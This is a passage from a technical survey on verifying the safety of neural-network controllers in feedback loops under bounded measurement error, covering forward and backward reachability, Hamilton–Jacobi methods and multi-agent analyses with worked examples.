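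Another compromise is to use symbolic bounds only where a proof needs them. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) describes CARV, which refines the sets as far as the safety constraints require and limits the length of each symbolic calculation. It proved a simulated ground robot safe in 9.3 seconds, while splitting the starting set took 540 seconds. It also proved a six-dimensional quadrotor safe in 32 seconds, which neither splitting nor a fully symbolic calculation did. These are the developer's own comparisons on three problems, so they are better evidence that the idea works than of how much time it saves in general.

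### Splitting the starting set

Affine bounds are tighter over a small set, because more neurons are either always on or always off. An analyst can therefore split the starting set into cells, compute the next set for each cell, and take the union. On the robot's third step, splitting the set of positions in half moves the lower limit from −0.158 to −0.137, and very fine cells bring it to the exact value of −0.091. Splitting also improves the crude method that bounds commands separately, shrinking its first set from [−0.68, 1.28] to [0.04, 0.56] with ten cells.

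Smaller state cells do not reduce measurement error. A robot whose position is known exactly still produces readings spread over 0.2 metres, and a deep network's output may change slope many times within that spread. If the bounds remain loose, the analyst also has to split the range of errors into cells and include every combination of state cell and error cell.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six, so it is better to split only where it helps. Everett and colleagues simulate some runs first, then repeatedly split the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. The simulations only determine which cell to split, so the guarantee does not depend on them. The software in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* can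 instead split along the coordinate whose width multiplied by its coefficient in the affine bound is largest. It processes tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor.

### Constant bias and correlated errors

The derivation uses the worst error at each step and does not assume that errors are independent, so the result covers every sequence of errors that stays within ε, including errors that repeat, drift slowly or depend on the robot's position. If the sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high, the example robot moves towards −0.1, which is the edge of the limiting set.

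The error sequence that causes the largest deviation depends on the controller. A controller that moves 1.5 times the measured distance towards the mark gives x(t+1) = −0.5x − 1.5e. With a constant error of 0.1, it settles 0.1 metres from the mark. With an error that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, it can swing between 0.3 and −0.3 indefinitely. A test with a constant error would therefore find only a third of the worst deviation. In the set computation, the half-width w becomes 0.5w + 0.15 at each step and approaches 0.3, which is the full worst deviation.

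The bound ε must cover all sources of error combined. If a sensor has an offset of up to 0.08 metres and its readings jitter by up to 0.05 metres, ε must be 0.13 metres.

If the engineer knows that the measurement error is a constant offset, allowing it to change at every step is needlessly conservative. The engineer can instead add the offset b to the state as an extra coordinate, with b(t+1) = b(t) and y = x + b. The analysis must then track the relation between x and b, using either symbolic bounds or sets with sloping sides. A box records only the separate ranges of x and b, so at the next step the analysis would again combine any offset in its range with any position in its range.

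### Filters in the loop

Most robots filter their readings, combining each new reading with earlier ones. The network then acts on an estimate that depends on past measurement errors, so the state x alone no longer determines what can happen next. The one-step bound still applies if the state is extended to include the filter's memory.

Take a filter that averages the new reading with its previous estimate s, and a controller that moves 80% of the estimated distance in either direction. The estimate is 0.5s + 0.5(x + e), so the combined system is

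x(t+1) = 0.6x − 0.4s − 0.4e

s(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5s + 0.5e

The same error e appears in both equations, so when a direction *a* mixes x and s, the analyst has to add the two coefficients of e before choosing its sign.

With errors of up to 0.1 metres, this robot can end up about 0.154 metres from the mark in the long run, compared with 0.1 without the filter. Averaging smooths out random jitter, but it also makes the estimate lag behind the moving robot, and a bad sequence of errors can then push the robot further off. Step-by-step boxes give a much looser bound because they don't keep the relation between the position and the filter's memory. If x and s both start within 0.1 of zero, the box for x grows by about 0.044 metres at every step, without limit, and after 100 steps it includes distances of up to about 4.5 metres. A symbolic calculation over the whole run keeps the relation and gives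 the 0.154 metres.

A better filter adds the commanded move to its old estimate before averaging. The difference d between its estimate and the true position then follows d(t+1) = 0.5d(t) + 0.5e(t+1), whatever the controller does. If d starts within 0.1 metres of zero, it stays within that range, so the robot's long-run limit is again 0.1 metres. For independent random errors, this filter cuts the typical error by about 42%. The worst-case bound does not improve, because a constant measurement error eventually carries over in full to the estimate. In this case the analyst could leave the filter out of the calculation and use 0.1 metres as the error bound on the filter's estimate.

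A Kalman filter, the standard choice in robotics, adjusts how much weight each new reading gets. For a linear system, the engineer can compute the weights in advance and insert them as known numbers. In the extended Kalman filter, used for nonlinear systems, the weights depend on the estimates, so the covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty in those estimates, must be added to the state. A drone with six state coordinates would gain 6 estimates and 21 distinct covariance entries, for a total of 33 coordinates, which is too many for uniform splitting.

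Rober treats computing future states from noisy measurements as an open problem. Methods exist for some systems in which both the estimator and the controller are neural networks, but he finds that existing methods do not incorporate standard components such as SLAM, in which a robot builds a map while locating itself on it.

### The 2021 experiments

Everett and colleagues tested measurement error on a simulated quadrotor controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The quadrotor's state consisted of three positions and three velocities. They allowed errors of ±0.001 in each reading and disturbances of ±0.005 in each coordinate of the motion. Computing boxes to bound the possible states over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds, and the boxes contained all the sampled states.

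The speed was an advance, but the experiment shows little about measurement error. If the positions are in metres, the sensors are accurate to a millimetre. The disturbance limit is five times the sensor limit, and the paper compares flights with both kinds of noise against flights with neither, so a reader cannot tell how much of the extra width comes from measurement error.

Their comparison of methods used no noise. The system was a double integrator, a mass that a controller pushes along a line, run for five steps with a network of ten hidden neurons. The last column gives the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus one.

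| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Affine bounds, state and command together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| The same with 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming | 42.57 | 207 |
| The same with 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 |

Keeping the state and the command together reduced the excess by a factor of about 400 without taking longer. After five steps the set was still more than a thousand times too large, but splitting reduced it. Semidefinite programming is a slower kind of optimisation that captures more of how neurons interact. The paper's main claim is that affine bounds give sets five times tighter than semidefinite programming in 150 times less time, but only the affine bounds used splitting in that comparison. When both methods used 16 cells, semidefinite programming was about three times tighter and 2,500 times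 slower. Affine bounds are still the better choice for a calculation that has to run many times.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Much of the progress since then has been in bounding networks on their own. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that eight teams entered tools in the competition, which uses common file formats and hardware so that results are comparable. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks in feedback loops. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names scalability as a continuing challenge, along with the limited range of properties that a user can state about a network.

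Other work extends the forward computation to harder dynamics. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* bounds each nonlinear function in the dynamics with piecewise-linear functions, then solves mixed-integer programs for the largest and smallest value of each coordinate. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers the motion between control updates, when a robot could have a collision that a step-by-step analysis would miss. It uses CROWN to bound the command at the start of each interval, then tracks the continuous motion using polynomials with an error margin.

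Verification is also now used during training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that a safety requirement can be attached to the end of the dynamics as extra network layers, so that one bound is enough to check it. CROWN's bounds vary smoothly enough with the network's weights that gradient-based training can adjust the weights to improve the bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that on a two-dimensional quadrotor, this kind of training produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

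Measurement error has received less attention than the rest of the problem. In the equations of *Parallel Differentiable Reachability*, the network receives the exact state. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), noise affects the motion but not the network's input. In the reachability examples of the α,β-CROWN tutorial (May 2026), the controller also receives the exact state, with x(t+1) = f(x, π(x)). A later part of the tutorial adds a bounded disturbance as a second input to the dynamics.

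A user can include measurement error the same way, because the software accepts any chain of supported operations. The inputs become the state x and the error e, each with its own limits, and the function to bound becomes f(x, π(x + e)). The robot from the start of the section provides a quick test. For x between 1 and 2 and e between −0.1 and 0.1, a correct model returns 0.12 to 0.48, apart from rounding. A result of 0.18 to 0.42 means the user added the error to the state set instead of the network's input.

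## Finding the states from which measurement error can cause a failure

A forward computation can fail to certify a safe controller. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, trained a small network to steer a robot around a square obstacle. A robot that starts slightly above the obstacle's centre line passes over it, and one that starts slightly below passes under it. If the starting set straddles the line, a box containing both groups of paths also contains the obstacle. Splitting the starting set helps only if the cut follows the network's dividing line exactly. With measurement error, even an exact cut fails, because a robot near the line may measure its position as being on the other side.

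A backward computation starts from the obstacle instead. For this robot, it certified nine steps of motion in 2.35 seconds, while the forward computation took 0.5 seconds.

### The linear-program method

Running the network itself backwards is not practical. A ReLU output of zero could come from any negative input, and the weight matrices often have no inverse. Rober and colleagues use only forward bounds on the network, in three steps:

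1. Ignore the network. For each state coordinate, solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values from which some allowed command leads into the target set. These values form a box around the backreachable set.
2. Use CROWN to compute affine bounds on the network over that box.
3. Solve the linear programs again, now requiring the command to lie between those bounds. The result is a smaller box, which contains the backprojection set.

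The network's real command always lies between the bounds, so the third step never removes a state that leads into the obstacle. The published programs have "min" and "max" swapped by mistake. An earlier backward algorithm by Everett and colleagues finds states that are guaranteed to reach the target. This works when the target is a goal, but when it is an obstacle, the algorithm would miss states that might reach it but are not guaranteed to.

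### Adding the measurement error

In this method the network reads the exact state. The first step ignores the network, so measurement error does not affect it, but the other two steps have to change. The analyst widens the box by ε on every side before running CROWN, and then applies the bounds to the reading x + e instead of to x:

Φ(x + e) + β ≤ u ≤ Ψ(x + e) + α, with −ε ≤ e ≤ ε

The constraints are still linear, so the solver can treat e as another unknown and find the most harmful error. All the commands in a step must use the same e, because the network computes them from the same reading.

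The track robot from the first section shows what happens if an analyst makes only part of this change. Its controller is −0.75 · max(0, y − 1), and its readings are off by up to 0.2 metres. Its motor can move it 2 metres in a step, and the danger zone extends 0.9 metres from the wall. The first step gives a box from 0 to 2.9 metres, so the readings run from −0.2 to 3.1. Over that range, CROWN's lower bound on the command is about −0.477(y + 0.2). The third step gives an upper limit of 2.09 metres, although the exact backprojection set ends at 1.2.

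The limit is too high because the bounds have to hold over the whole 2.9 metres. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats the last two steps, each time requiring the bounds to hold only over the set just found. For the track robot, the limit falls to 1.72, then 1.53, then 1.41 metres, and approaches 1.2.

| Where the analyst includes the error | Limit after one pass (metres) | Limit after many passes (metres) |
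| --- | --- | --- |
| In the CROWN box and the constraints | 2.09 | 1.2 |
| In the CROWN box only | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| Nowhere | 1.77 | 0.9 |

After one pass, all three limits are above 1.2 metres, so the two faulty calculations appear sound. Their limits are still loose enough to cover the missing states, but refinement removes that looseness. Both calculations would eventually certify a robot at 1.1 metres as safe, even though its sensor can read 1.3 metres and the robot can then move to 0.875 metres, inside the danger zone. A test of the software should therefore use the refined sets.

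DRIP also replaces boxes with sets that have sloping sides, whose directions come from the target set. In its experiments, the bounds were up to 371 times tighter than those of earlier methods and took about 0.3 seconds to compute. But the number of sides can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, and the experiments again assume exact readings.

### Going back several steps

To go back another step, the analyst uses the backprojection set as the new target. With errors of 0.2 metres, the track robot's exact sets extend to 1.2, 2.4 and 4.4 metres after one, two and three steps. Each further step adds the 2 metres that the motor allows, so a robot starting at any distance could eventually reach the danger zone. With errors of at most 0.1 metres, the first set ends at 0.9 metres and adds nothing to the danger zone, so a robot that starts outside the zone never enters it. Once a set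 fits inside its target, all later sets do too, so *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) stops the calculation early when this happens.

Boxes accumulate excess in this direction as well, because each step treats the previous step's excess states as unsafe. One remedy is to require each state to pass through all the later sets and satisfy the network's bounds at every step. On a double integrator, this cut the excess area from about 22 times the true area to 2.7 times, but took 2.5 times as much computation. With measurement error, the program needs a separate e for each step, because a single e would cover only a constant offset.

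Splitting the backreachable set also tightens the bounds. For a quadrotor with six state coordinates, dividing each coordinate into five gave 15,625 cells, and the computation took 3,796 seconds. The later paper reduced this to 28 seconds by splitting mainly where random samples suggested the computed set was too large, and by skipping programs that could not change the result.

Backward sets can also reveal faults in a controller. In the same paper, a network output a robot's heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both endpoints point right. It commanded an angle near 0 when the robot was just above a certain line and near 2π when it was just below. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so somewhere between those positions it had to command π, which points left. That command steered robots just to the right of the obstacle into it. The dangerous strip is thin when readings are exact, but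 with measurement error, a robot within ε of the strip may receive a reading from inside it.

### FaBRIC

Linear programs require linear dynamics. The equations for a turning vehicle contain sines and cosines, so Rober and colleagues use piecewise-linear bounds and mixed-integer programs, as in the forward computation.

FaBRIC, the method in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (March 2026), extends DRIP's refinement to such dynamics. It also splits the time horizon, computing sets forward from the starting set for most of the steps and backward from the obstacle for the rest. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the obstacle and the last of them also avoids all the backward sets. For a simulated car, FaBRIC covered a 50-step horizon with 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps.

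On that car, the refined backward sets were over 40 times smaller by volume than those of the earlier mixed-integer method, and on a six-coordinate aircraft model they were over 2,900 times smaller. The earlier method often ran out of time and returned looser bounds, so the time limit accounts for part of this difference. The combined strategy showed that the system avoids the unsafe states about 4 to 7 times faster than forward analysis on the car and 1.7 times faster on the aircraft. On an easier problem, it was about 3 times slower.

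FaBRIC does not model measurement error. Its equation for the next state is

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ · (F(x(t)) + u(x(t)) + ϵ)

where δ is the length of a time step and F describes the motion without control. The term ϵ is outside the controller u, which reads the exact state, so ϵ represents a disturbance to the motion. In the experiments it is at most 0.0001 in one coordinate of the car and zero for the aircraft.

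An analyst could add measurement error by making x + e the network's input in both the forward and the backward programs. The limits on each neuron would then have to hold over a domain widened by ε, and more neurons would need a 0-or-1 variable. The published run times are therefore a poor guide to how long the modified programs would take to solve.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

RoVer-CoRe, a method Lin and colleagues published in November 2025, includes measurement error from the start. It computes a safety margin for each state on a grid, so it does not need boxes or other shapes to represent the unsafe set.

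Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The margin of a run is the smallest l(x) that occurs in it. In ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the value function V(x, t) is the margin from state x at time t to the final time T, when the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance the worst:

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l(x(τ)) for τ from t to T

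A state is unsafe if V is zero or less. The calculation starts at T, where V = l, and works backwards using

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here f is the velocity of the state, and ∇V describes how V changes between neighbouring states. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is that rate when both sides play optimally. The term l(x) − V keeps V from exceeding l, so a run that enters the failure set and then leaves still counts as a failure.

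For a robot that acts on measurements, Lin and colleagues join the sensor p, the estimator q and the controller π to the dynamics:

h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d)

The only free inputs are the disturbance d and the error e, and both act as adversaries. The maximum over commands disappears, leaving

H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e)

In their experiments, the estimate q(p(x), e) is simply x + e, with a limit on each coordinate of e.

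The track robot, again with errors of up to 0.2 metres, also illustrates the version with discrete steps. At 2 metres from the wall, the margin is 1.1 if no steps remain. With one step left, the robot moves to 1.1 metres under the worst reading, 2.2, and the margin falls to 0.2. With two steps left, it can continue to 0.875 metres, so the margin is −0.025 and the starting state at 2 metres is unsafe. This agrees with the two-step backprojection set, which extends to 2.4 metres.

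### Bounding the Hamiltonian for a network

For a simple controller, the worst error at each state can be found exactly. For a network, that means minimising over a complicated function at every grid point. Lin and colleagues instead use α,β-CROWN to find a lower and an upper limit on each command at state x, over all errors within the bound. These limits form a box of commands U(x), and

H ≥ min over d, and over u in U(x), of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

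A lower H gives a lower V and therefore a larger unsafe set, so the result is sound but may be conservative.

The crude method of the previous section also bounded commands, but separately from the state, whereas U(x) is specific to each state. When the track robot is at 2 metres, its readings run from 1.8 to 2.2 metres and its commands from −0.9 to −0.6. This range excludes the command meant for a robot at 3 metres. With a single command and tight limits, the box is exact because every value in it results from some reading. With two commands, such as speed and steering, the box may include pairs that no reading produces.

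### Why the controller has to be fixed

The ordinary calculation assumes that the controller sees the true state. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and a robot must turn left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre. Each state has a safe command, so the ordinary calculation marks both as safe. But if measurement error can produce the reading "centre" in both states, a controller that sees only this reading must give the same command in both, and the robot will crash in at least one of them.

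With a fixed controller, each reading determines a command, and the analysis only has to find the worst error. Designing the best controller is harder because a good command may depend on all the earlier readings, since they could indicate which side of centre the robot is on. The value function then has to depend on the information from those readings as well as the robot's position.

Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, analyzed reachability under random measurement errors by replacing the state with a sufficient statistic, a summary of past readings that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Their companion paper, *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2014), gives what they describe as the first numerical results for the problem, on a temperature-control example.

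Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, apply a similar idea to robots that use a standard filter. They add the filter's estimate and covariance to the state and treat the gap between each measurement and the filter's prediction as a bounded adversarial disturbance. A car with three unknown coordinates then needs nine coordinates, three for the estimates and six for the covariance entries. An ordinary grid can't handle that many, so they train a neural network to approximate the value function.

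In simulation, their controller almost eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard safety filter treated the state estimate as exact. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than RoVer-CoRe's. The guarantee assumes that errors in the state estimate follow a bell curve, and it gives a probability of safety at each instant, which Paudel and Borquez distinguish from safety over a whole run. An inaccurate value network could also mark an unsafe state as safe.

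### The taxiing aircraft

Lin and colleagues' aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. Its controller computes a turning rate from the estimated distance and heading, using one gain for each. This formula is simple enough to give the worst errors directly. Each has its largest allowed size and whichever sign reduces the margin. (The paper prints "sin" where it evidently means "sign".) Solving for 20 seconds of motion on a grid of about a million states took at most 2 seconds.

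The proof of safety held for coverage up to 0.9968, but at 0.997 the aircraft's starting state was no longer safe with the original gains. Lin and colleagues then repeated the calculation for other pairs of gains and found some that were safe at 0.997. With one unsafe pair, the controller reacted so strongly to distance errors that the aircraft overcorrected and left the runway. Such a search can improve a controller without solving the full design problem, but it compares only controllers of one form.

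The result specifies the tolerated error precisely. Because the analysis does not over-approximate the controller, the result is informative whether it shows safety or a possible failure. It holds for one starting state and 20 seconds of motion, provided that every reading stays inside the box.

### The rover

The second study concerns the rover with headlights, which moves at 1 metre per second among obstacles and estimates its position by camera. In the dark, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. After 5 seconds without lights, the errors can reach 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians. The same position is more dangerous when the estimate is older, so time becomes a fourth grid coordinate.

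Lin and colleagues analysed a conventional controller stored as a table and a network trained to imitate it. Computing the command limits on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and solving for the value function took another 20 seconds. The network's unsafe sets were consistently larger than the table's. Imperfect imitation and loose CROWN bounds both contribute to the difference, and the experiment does not separate their effects. A state inside the network's unsafe set may therefore be safe.

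As described in the first section, 10,000 random simulations per state missed unsafe states. Those simulations used only the table, and the paper does not similarly test how tight the network's sets are. Lin and colleagues also used the computed sets to decide when the rover should switch on its lights.

### Comparison with NNV 2.0

To measure how much the grid reduces conservatism, Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, an established tool that propagates sets. Both tools analysed the same network, which has two layers of 128 neurons and steers a rover towards a goal behind one round obstacle of radius 1 metre. The error bounds were the round numbers mentioned earlier, 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians. The table gives the volume of the unsafe set in square metres times radians. The obstacle accounts for about 19.7 of each volume, and the last column excludes that part.

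| Horizon (seconds) | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect. Much of the growth disappears when the obstacle is excluded from the sets, because the obstacle makes up most of RoVer-CoRe's set at half a second but only a sixth of it at 2.5 seconds. NNV's sets are still far larger at every horizon, but the figures don't show that its relative disadvantage grows with time.

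NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. RoVer-CoRe took about 17 seconds for the network bounds and 10 seconds for the value function on one graphics processor. The speeds are hard to compare because the hardware was different. RoVer-CoRe's developers also ran the test and chose NNV's settings, and they used only one network and one obstacle. They tried a tighter setting for NNV, which reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but became impractical for longer horizons. The result is good evidence that a grid gives tighter sets on small problems like this one.

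The grid avoids the wrapping effect but introduces numerical error, because the solver stores V only at grid points, which are 0.22 metres apart across the runway in the aircraft study. A strict proof would need a bound on the error between these points, and a state very close to the computed boundary could be misclassified.

### The cost of more coordinates

Grid methods scale badly with the number of state coordinates. With 100 points per coordinate, one rover with a position and a heading needs a million grid points, while two rovers need a trillion. Storing one value per point for two rovers would take about 4 terabytes. If the network bounds took as long per point as they did in the NNV comparison, computing them would take about 200 days instead of 17 seconds.

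The linear-program method solves two linear programs per coordinate for each cell and time step, so it can handle more coordinates if a few cells are enough. However, its sets are looser, and the quadrotor still needed 750 cells. For two agents, describing one agent's position relative to the other's helps both methods by reducing the number of coordinates, when the motion and the controllers allow it.

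## How measurement errors combine across agents

Using relative positions reduces the number of coordinates but combines two measurements. If each robot's reported position is off by at most ε in a coordinate, the difference between the two can be off by up to 2ε. Dong and colleagues allow an error of 0.5 metres, so two robots whose centres are 1.4 metres apart along one axis can appear 0.4 to 2.4 metres apart.

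Whether the error bound doubles depends on the sensor. The drones that Hsieh and colleagues studied estimate relative position directly, so only one error bound applies. An offset that affects both reported positions equally, such as a misplaced map origin, cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Giving every relative position its own error of up to 2ε is sound but conservative. Suppose robot A subtracts its own reported position from those of B and C. An error in A's position shifts both results by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the computed distance between B and C, which is off by at most 2ε. An analysis that uses a separate error for each relative position allows that distance to be off by up to 4ε.

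A misread position can also change several commands at once, because every network that uses it receives the error. An agent with perfect readings may still have to deal with a neighbour's mistake. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes how a small change to one agent's input often changes its action, which blocks a neighbour until the whole team jams. For four agents on small grid maps, it reports a success rate of 95.8% with clean inputs and 2.5% under the strongest attack. The drop shows how fragile that policy can be, but it doesn't indicate how often the policy would fail in use, because real sensors seldom produce errors as harmful as a deliberate attack.

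### Shared and private measurements

Agents have shared measurements if all their controllers read the same values, errors included. For example, a ceiling camera may broadcast every robot's position to the whole team. Agents have private measurements if each controller has its own readings, as when each robot carries its own laser scanner.

Take two followers that track a leader along a straight road. Follower i should stay dᵢ metres behind the leader, and at each step it covers half the measured distance to that place. It knows its own position xᵢ exactly, but its reading of the leader's position p is off by eᵢ, which is at most 0.5 metres either way:

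xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + 0.5 · (p(t) + eᵢ(t) − dᵢ − xᵢ(t))

Subtracting the second follower's equation from the first gives the gap g between them:

g(t+1) = 0.5 · g(t) + 0.5 · (d₂ − d₁) + 0.5 · (e₁(t) − e₂(t))

With a shared measurement, e₁ and e₂ are equal and the last term is zero, so the gap is the same as with perfect readings. With private measurements, one follower may read 0.5 metres too high and the other 0.5 metres too low, which changes the gap by 0.5 metres in one step. If these errors persist, the change grows to 0.75 metres after two steps and approaches 1 metre.

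If the followers should be 1.5 metres apart and must never be closer than 0.8 metres, the system is safe when they share a measurement. But when each follower has its own private measurement, the gap can fall to 1 metre and then to 0.75, which violates the limit. A proof for shared measurements therefore may not hold for private ones, whereas a proof that covers all private errors also covers shared errors, because these are the case where the private errors are equal.

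The shared error cancels here only because both followers respond to it equally. It still moves both relative to the leader, by up to 0.25 metres in one step and 0.5 metres in the long run. If the followers cover fractions k₁ and k₂ of the measured distance, a shared error changes the gap between them by up to |k₁ − k₂|ε per step, and private errors change it by up to (k₁ + k₂)ε. For fractions of 0.5 and 0.3, these limits are 0.1 and 0.4 metres. Two copies of the same ReLU network can also respond differently to the same error, because the network's slope depends on its input.

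Private errors can also make agents disagree about what each should do. Suppose robots A and B approach each other along an east–west corridor, with B 0.2 metres further north. While they are still several metres apart, each moves 0.5 metres north or south, away from the side where it sees the other.

| Readings | A moves | B moves | Sideways separation afterwards (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
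| Both correct | south | north | 1.2 |
| Both show B further south | north | south | 0.8 |
| Only A's shows B further south | north | north | 0.2 |

When both robots have the same wrong reading, they swap sides and still pass each other, but when only A's reading is wrong, they block each other.

Dong and colleagues assume that every network receives the same joint measurement of all the agents, so an error in robot A's measured position is the same for A's controller and B's. Their guarantee applies to robots that receive their positions from a common source, but not to robots that observe each other with their own sensors. They leave that case to future work.

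Private measurements also make the computation larger. If ten agents each measure the two-dimensional positions of all ten, there are 200 error variables per step, compared with 20 if they share one measurement. Some systems fall between these cases. If robots broadcast their positions but one misses a message and uses an old value, the measurement is no longer shared. Fog can make every camera less accurate at once, but their errors still differ.

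### Splitting the computation by agent

The choice of which agents' states a controller uses does not determine whether the agents share measurements. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, distinguish three arrangements. In centralised control, each agent's command depends on the states of all agents; in distributed control, on the states of some of the others, called its neighbours; and in decentralised control, only on its own state. Even in centralised control, measurements can be private if every agent observes the whole team with its own sensors.

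An obvious way to analyse a team is to stack all the agents' states into one long list and treat the team as a single system. Every calculation then includes every agent's network. Gates and colleagues use the fact that an agent's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states:

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Bᵢ uᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t)

The sum runs over the neighbours j, the matrix Aᵢⱼ describes how neighbour j physically affects agent i, and wᵢ is a known outside input. Networks compute the command uᵢ from xᵢ and the neighbours' states.

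For each agent, the method starts from a box that contains the agent's state and its neighbours' states. Quadratic inequalities describe this box, the ReLUs and a proposed limit on one coordinate of the agent's next state. A semidefinite program then finds the tightest limit that can be proved from these inequalities. Two programs per coordinate give the upper and lower sides of the agent's next box, and the next step starts from the new boxes of all the agents. The whole-system method needs the same number of programs, but each program in the per-agent method contains only one agent's controller, and different agents' programs can run in parallel.

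The main test was a platoon of vehicles, each following the one in front. Each vehicle's state consists of its spacing error, speed and acceleration, and its network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The table gives the computation time in seconds.

| Vehicles | Split by agent | Whole system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 |
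| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 |

For five vehicles, the whole-system method took more than 11 hours. Gates and colleagues report that both methods gave the same bounds, so the split saved time without widening the sets. They also computed sets for nine vehicles after a sudden change in the target speed, but only over five steps of 0.1 seconds.

The second test used a power network with four generation areas connected in a chain. Each area has four state coordinates, including its frequency deviation, and its controller's networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons. The computation covered three one-second steps after a load change in every area. These tests are good evidence that the split makes larger teams practical, but they don't show how much the boxes would widen over a longer run.

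Dong and colleagues describe this method as a single representation of all the agents. That description fits the slower whole-system method in the comparison.

Jafarpour and colleagues analysed a longer platoon, with up to 50 vehicles and 200 state coordinates. Only the leader had a neural network; the others followed using a conventional tracking controller. The model included uncertainty as a disturbance to the motion, so the result is evidence about scaling to many vehicles, not about how errors spread through many networks.

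### Adding measurement error to the split method

The networks in Gates and colleagues' equations take the true state as input. In a further platoon test, the matrices A and B could differ from their nominal values by 1%, but this model uncertainty is a poor substitute for measurement error. An error of 1% in B changes only the effect of a command, so it does nothing when the command is zero. A measurement error can produce a command even when the vehicle is in exactly the right place at the right speed and needs none.

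Widening a neighbour's box by ε is not enough either. Suppose that agent 2 pushes agent 1 by 0.3 times its own state, and agent 1's controller cancels the push:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.3 · x₂(t) + u₁(t)

u₁(t) = −0.3 · y₂(t)

If y₂ = x₂ + e and |e| ≤ 0.5, the next state is x₁ − 0.3e, which is off by up to 0.15. If a program uses a single variable for both x₂ and y₂, the two terms cancel however wide the variable's bounds are, and the program incorrectly computes that the error has no effect.

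The program therefore needs separate variables for the true states and for the network's input:

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Bᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ(t)) + wᵢ(t)

yᵢ(t) = (xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t), …) + eᵢ(t), with −ε ≤ eᵢ(t) ≤ ε

Here πᵢ is agent i's whole controller. The matrices multiply the true states, and the network's first layer multiplies yᵢ. One more quadratic inequality keeps the error within its bound. The rest of the proof works as before. For a platoon vehicle with one neighbour, the list of variables in each program would grow from 39 entries to at most 45, so the extra computation should be modest.

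Widening the box is enough for a neighbour that affects an agent only through the agent's readings, like the leader in the follower example. It does not work for the agent's own state, as with a single robot. In both of Gates and colleagues' test systems, the neighbours also affect each other directly.

With the errors included, the split method covers private measurements because it takes the worst-case error for each agent separately. After one step from known positions, each follower's box extends 0.25 metres either way, so together the boxes allow the gap to change by 0.5 metres. This bound is exact for private measurements and sound but conservative for a shared measurement, where the true change is zero. To get a tighter bound for a shared measurement, the analysis must keep both followers in one program with the same error variable.

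A shared error can do more harm in the platoon than in the follower example. Each controller reads the speed of the vehicle in front minus its own. Suppose vehicle 2 broadcasts a speed that is too high and also uses it for its own control. Vehicle 2 brakes because it appears to be going too fast, and vehicle 3 accelerates because vehicle 2 appears to be pulling away, so the same error moves the two vehicles towards each other.

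### Agents with memory

Some networks keep a memory of earlier readings, so a past error can affect later commands, as with the filters discussed above. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify teams of such agents against requirements written in linear temporal logic. This logic combines conditions on the state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express requirements that a set of forbidden states cannot, for instance that an agent eventually reaches its target and stays there.

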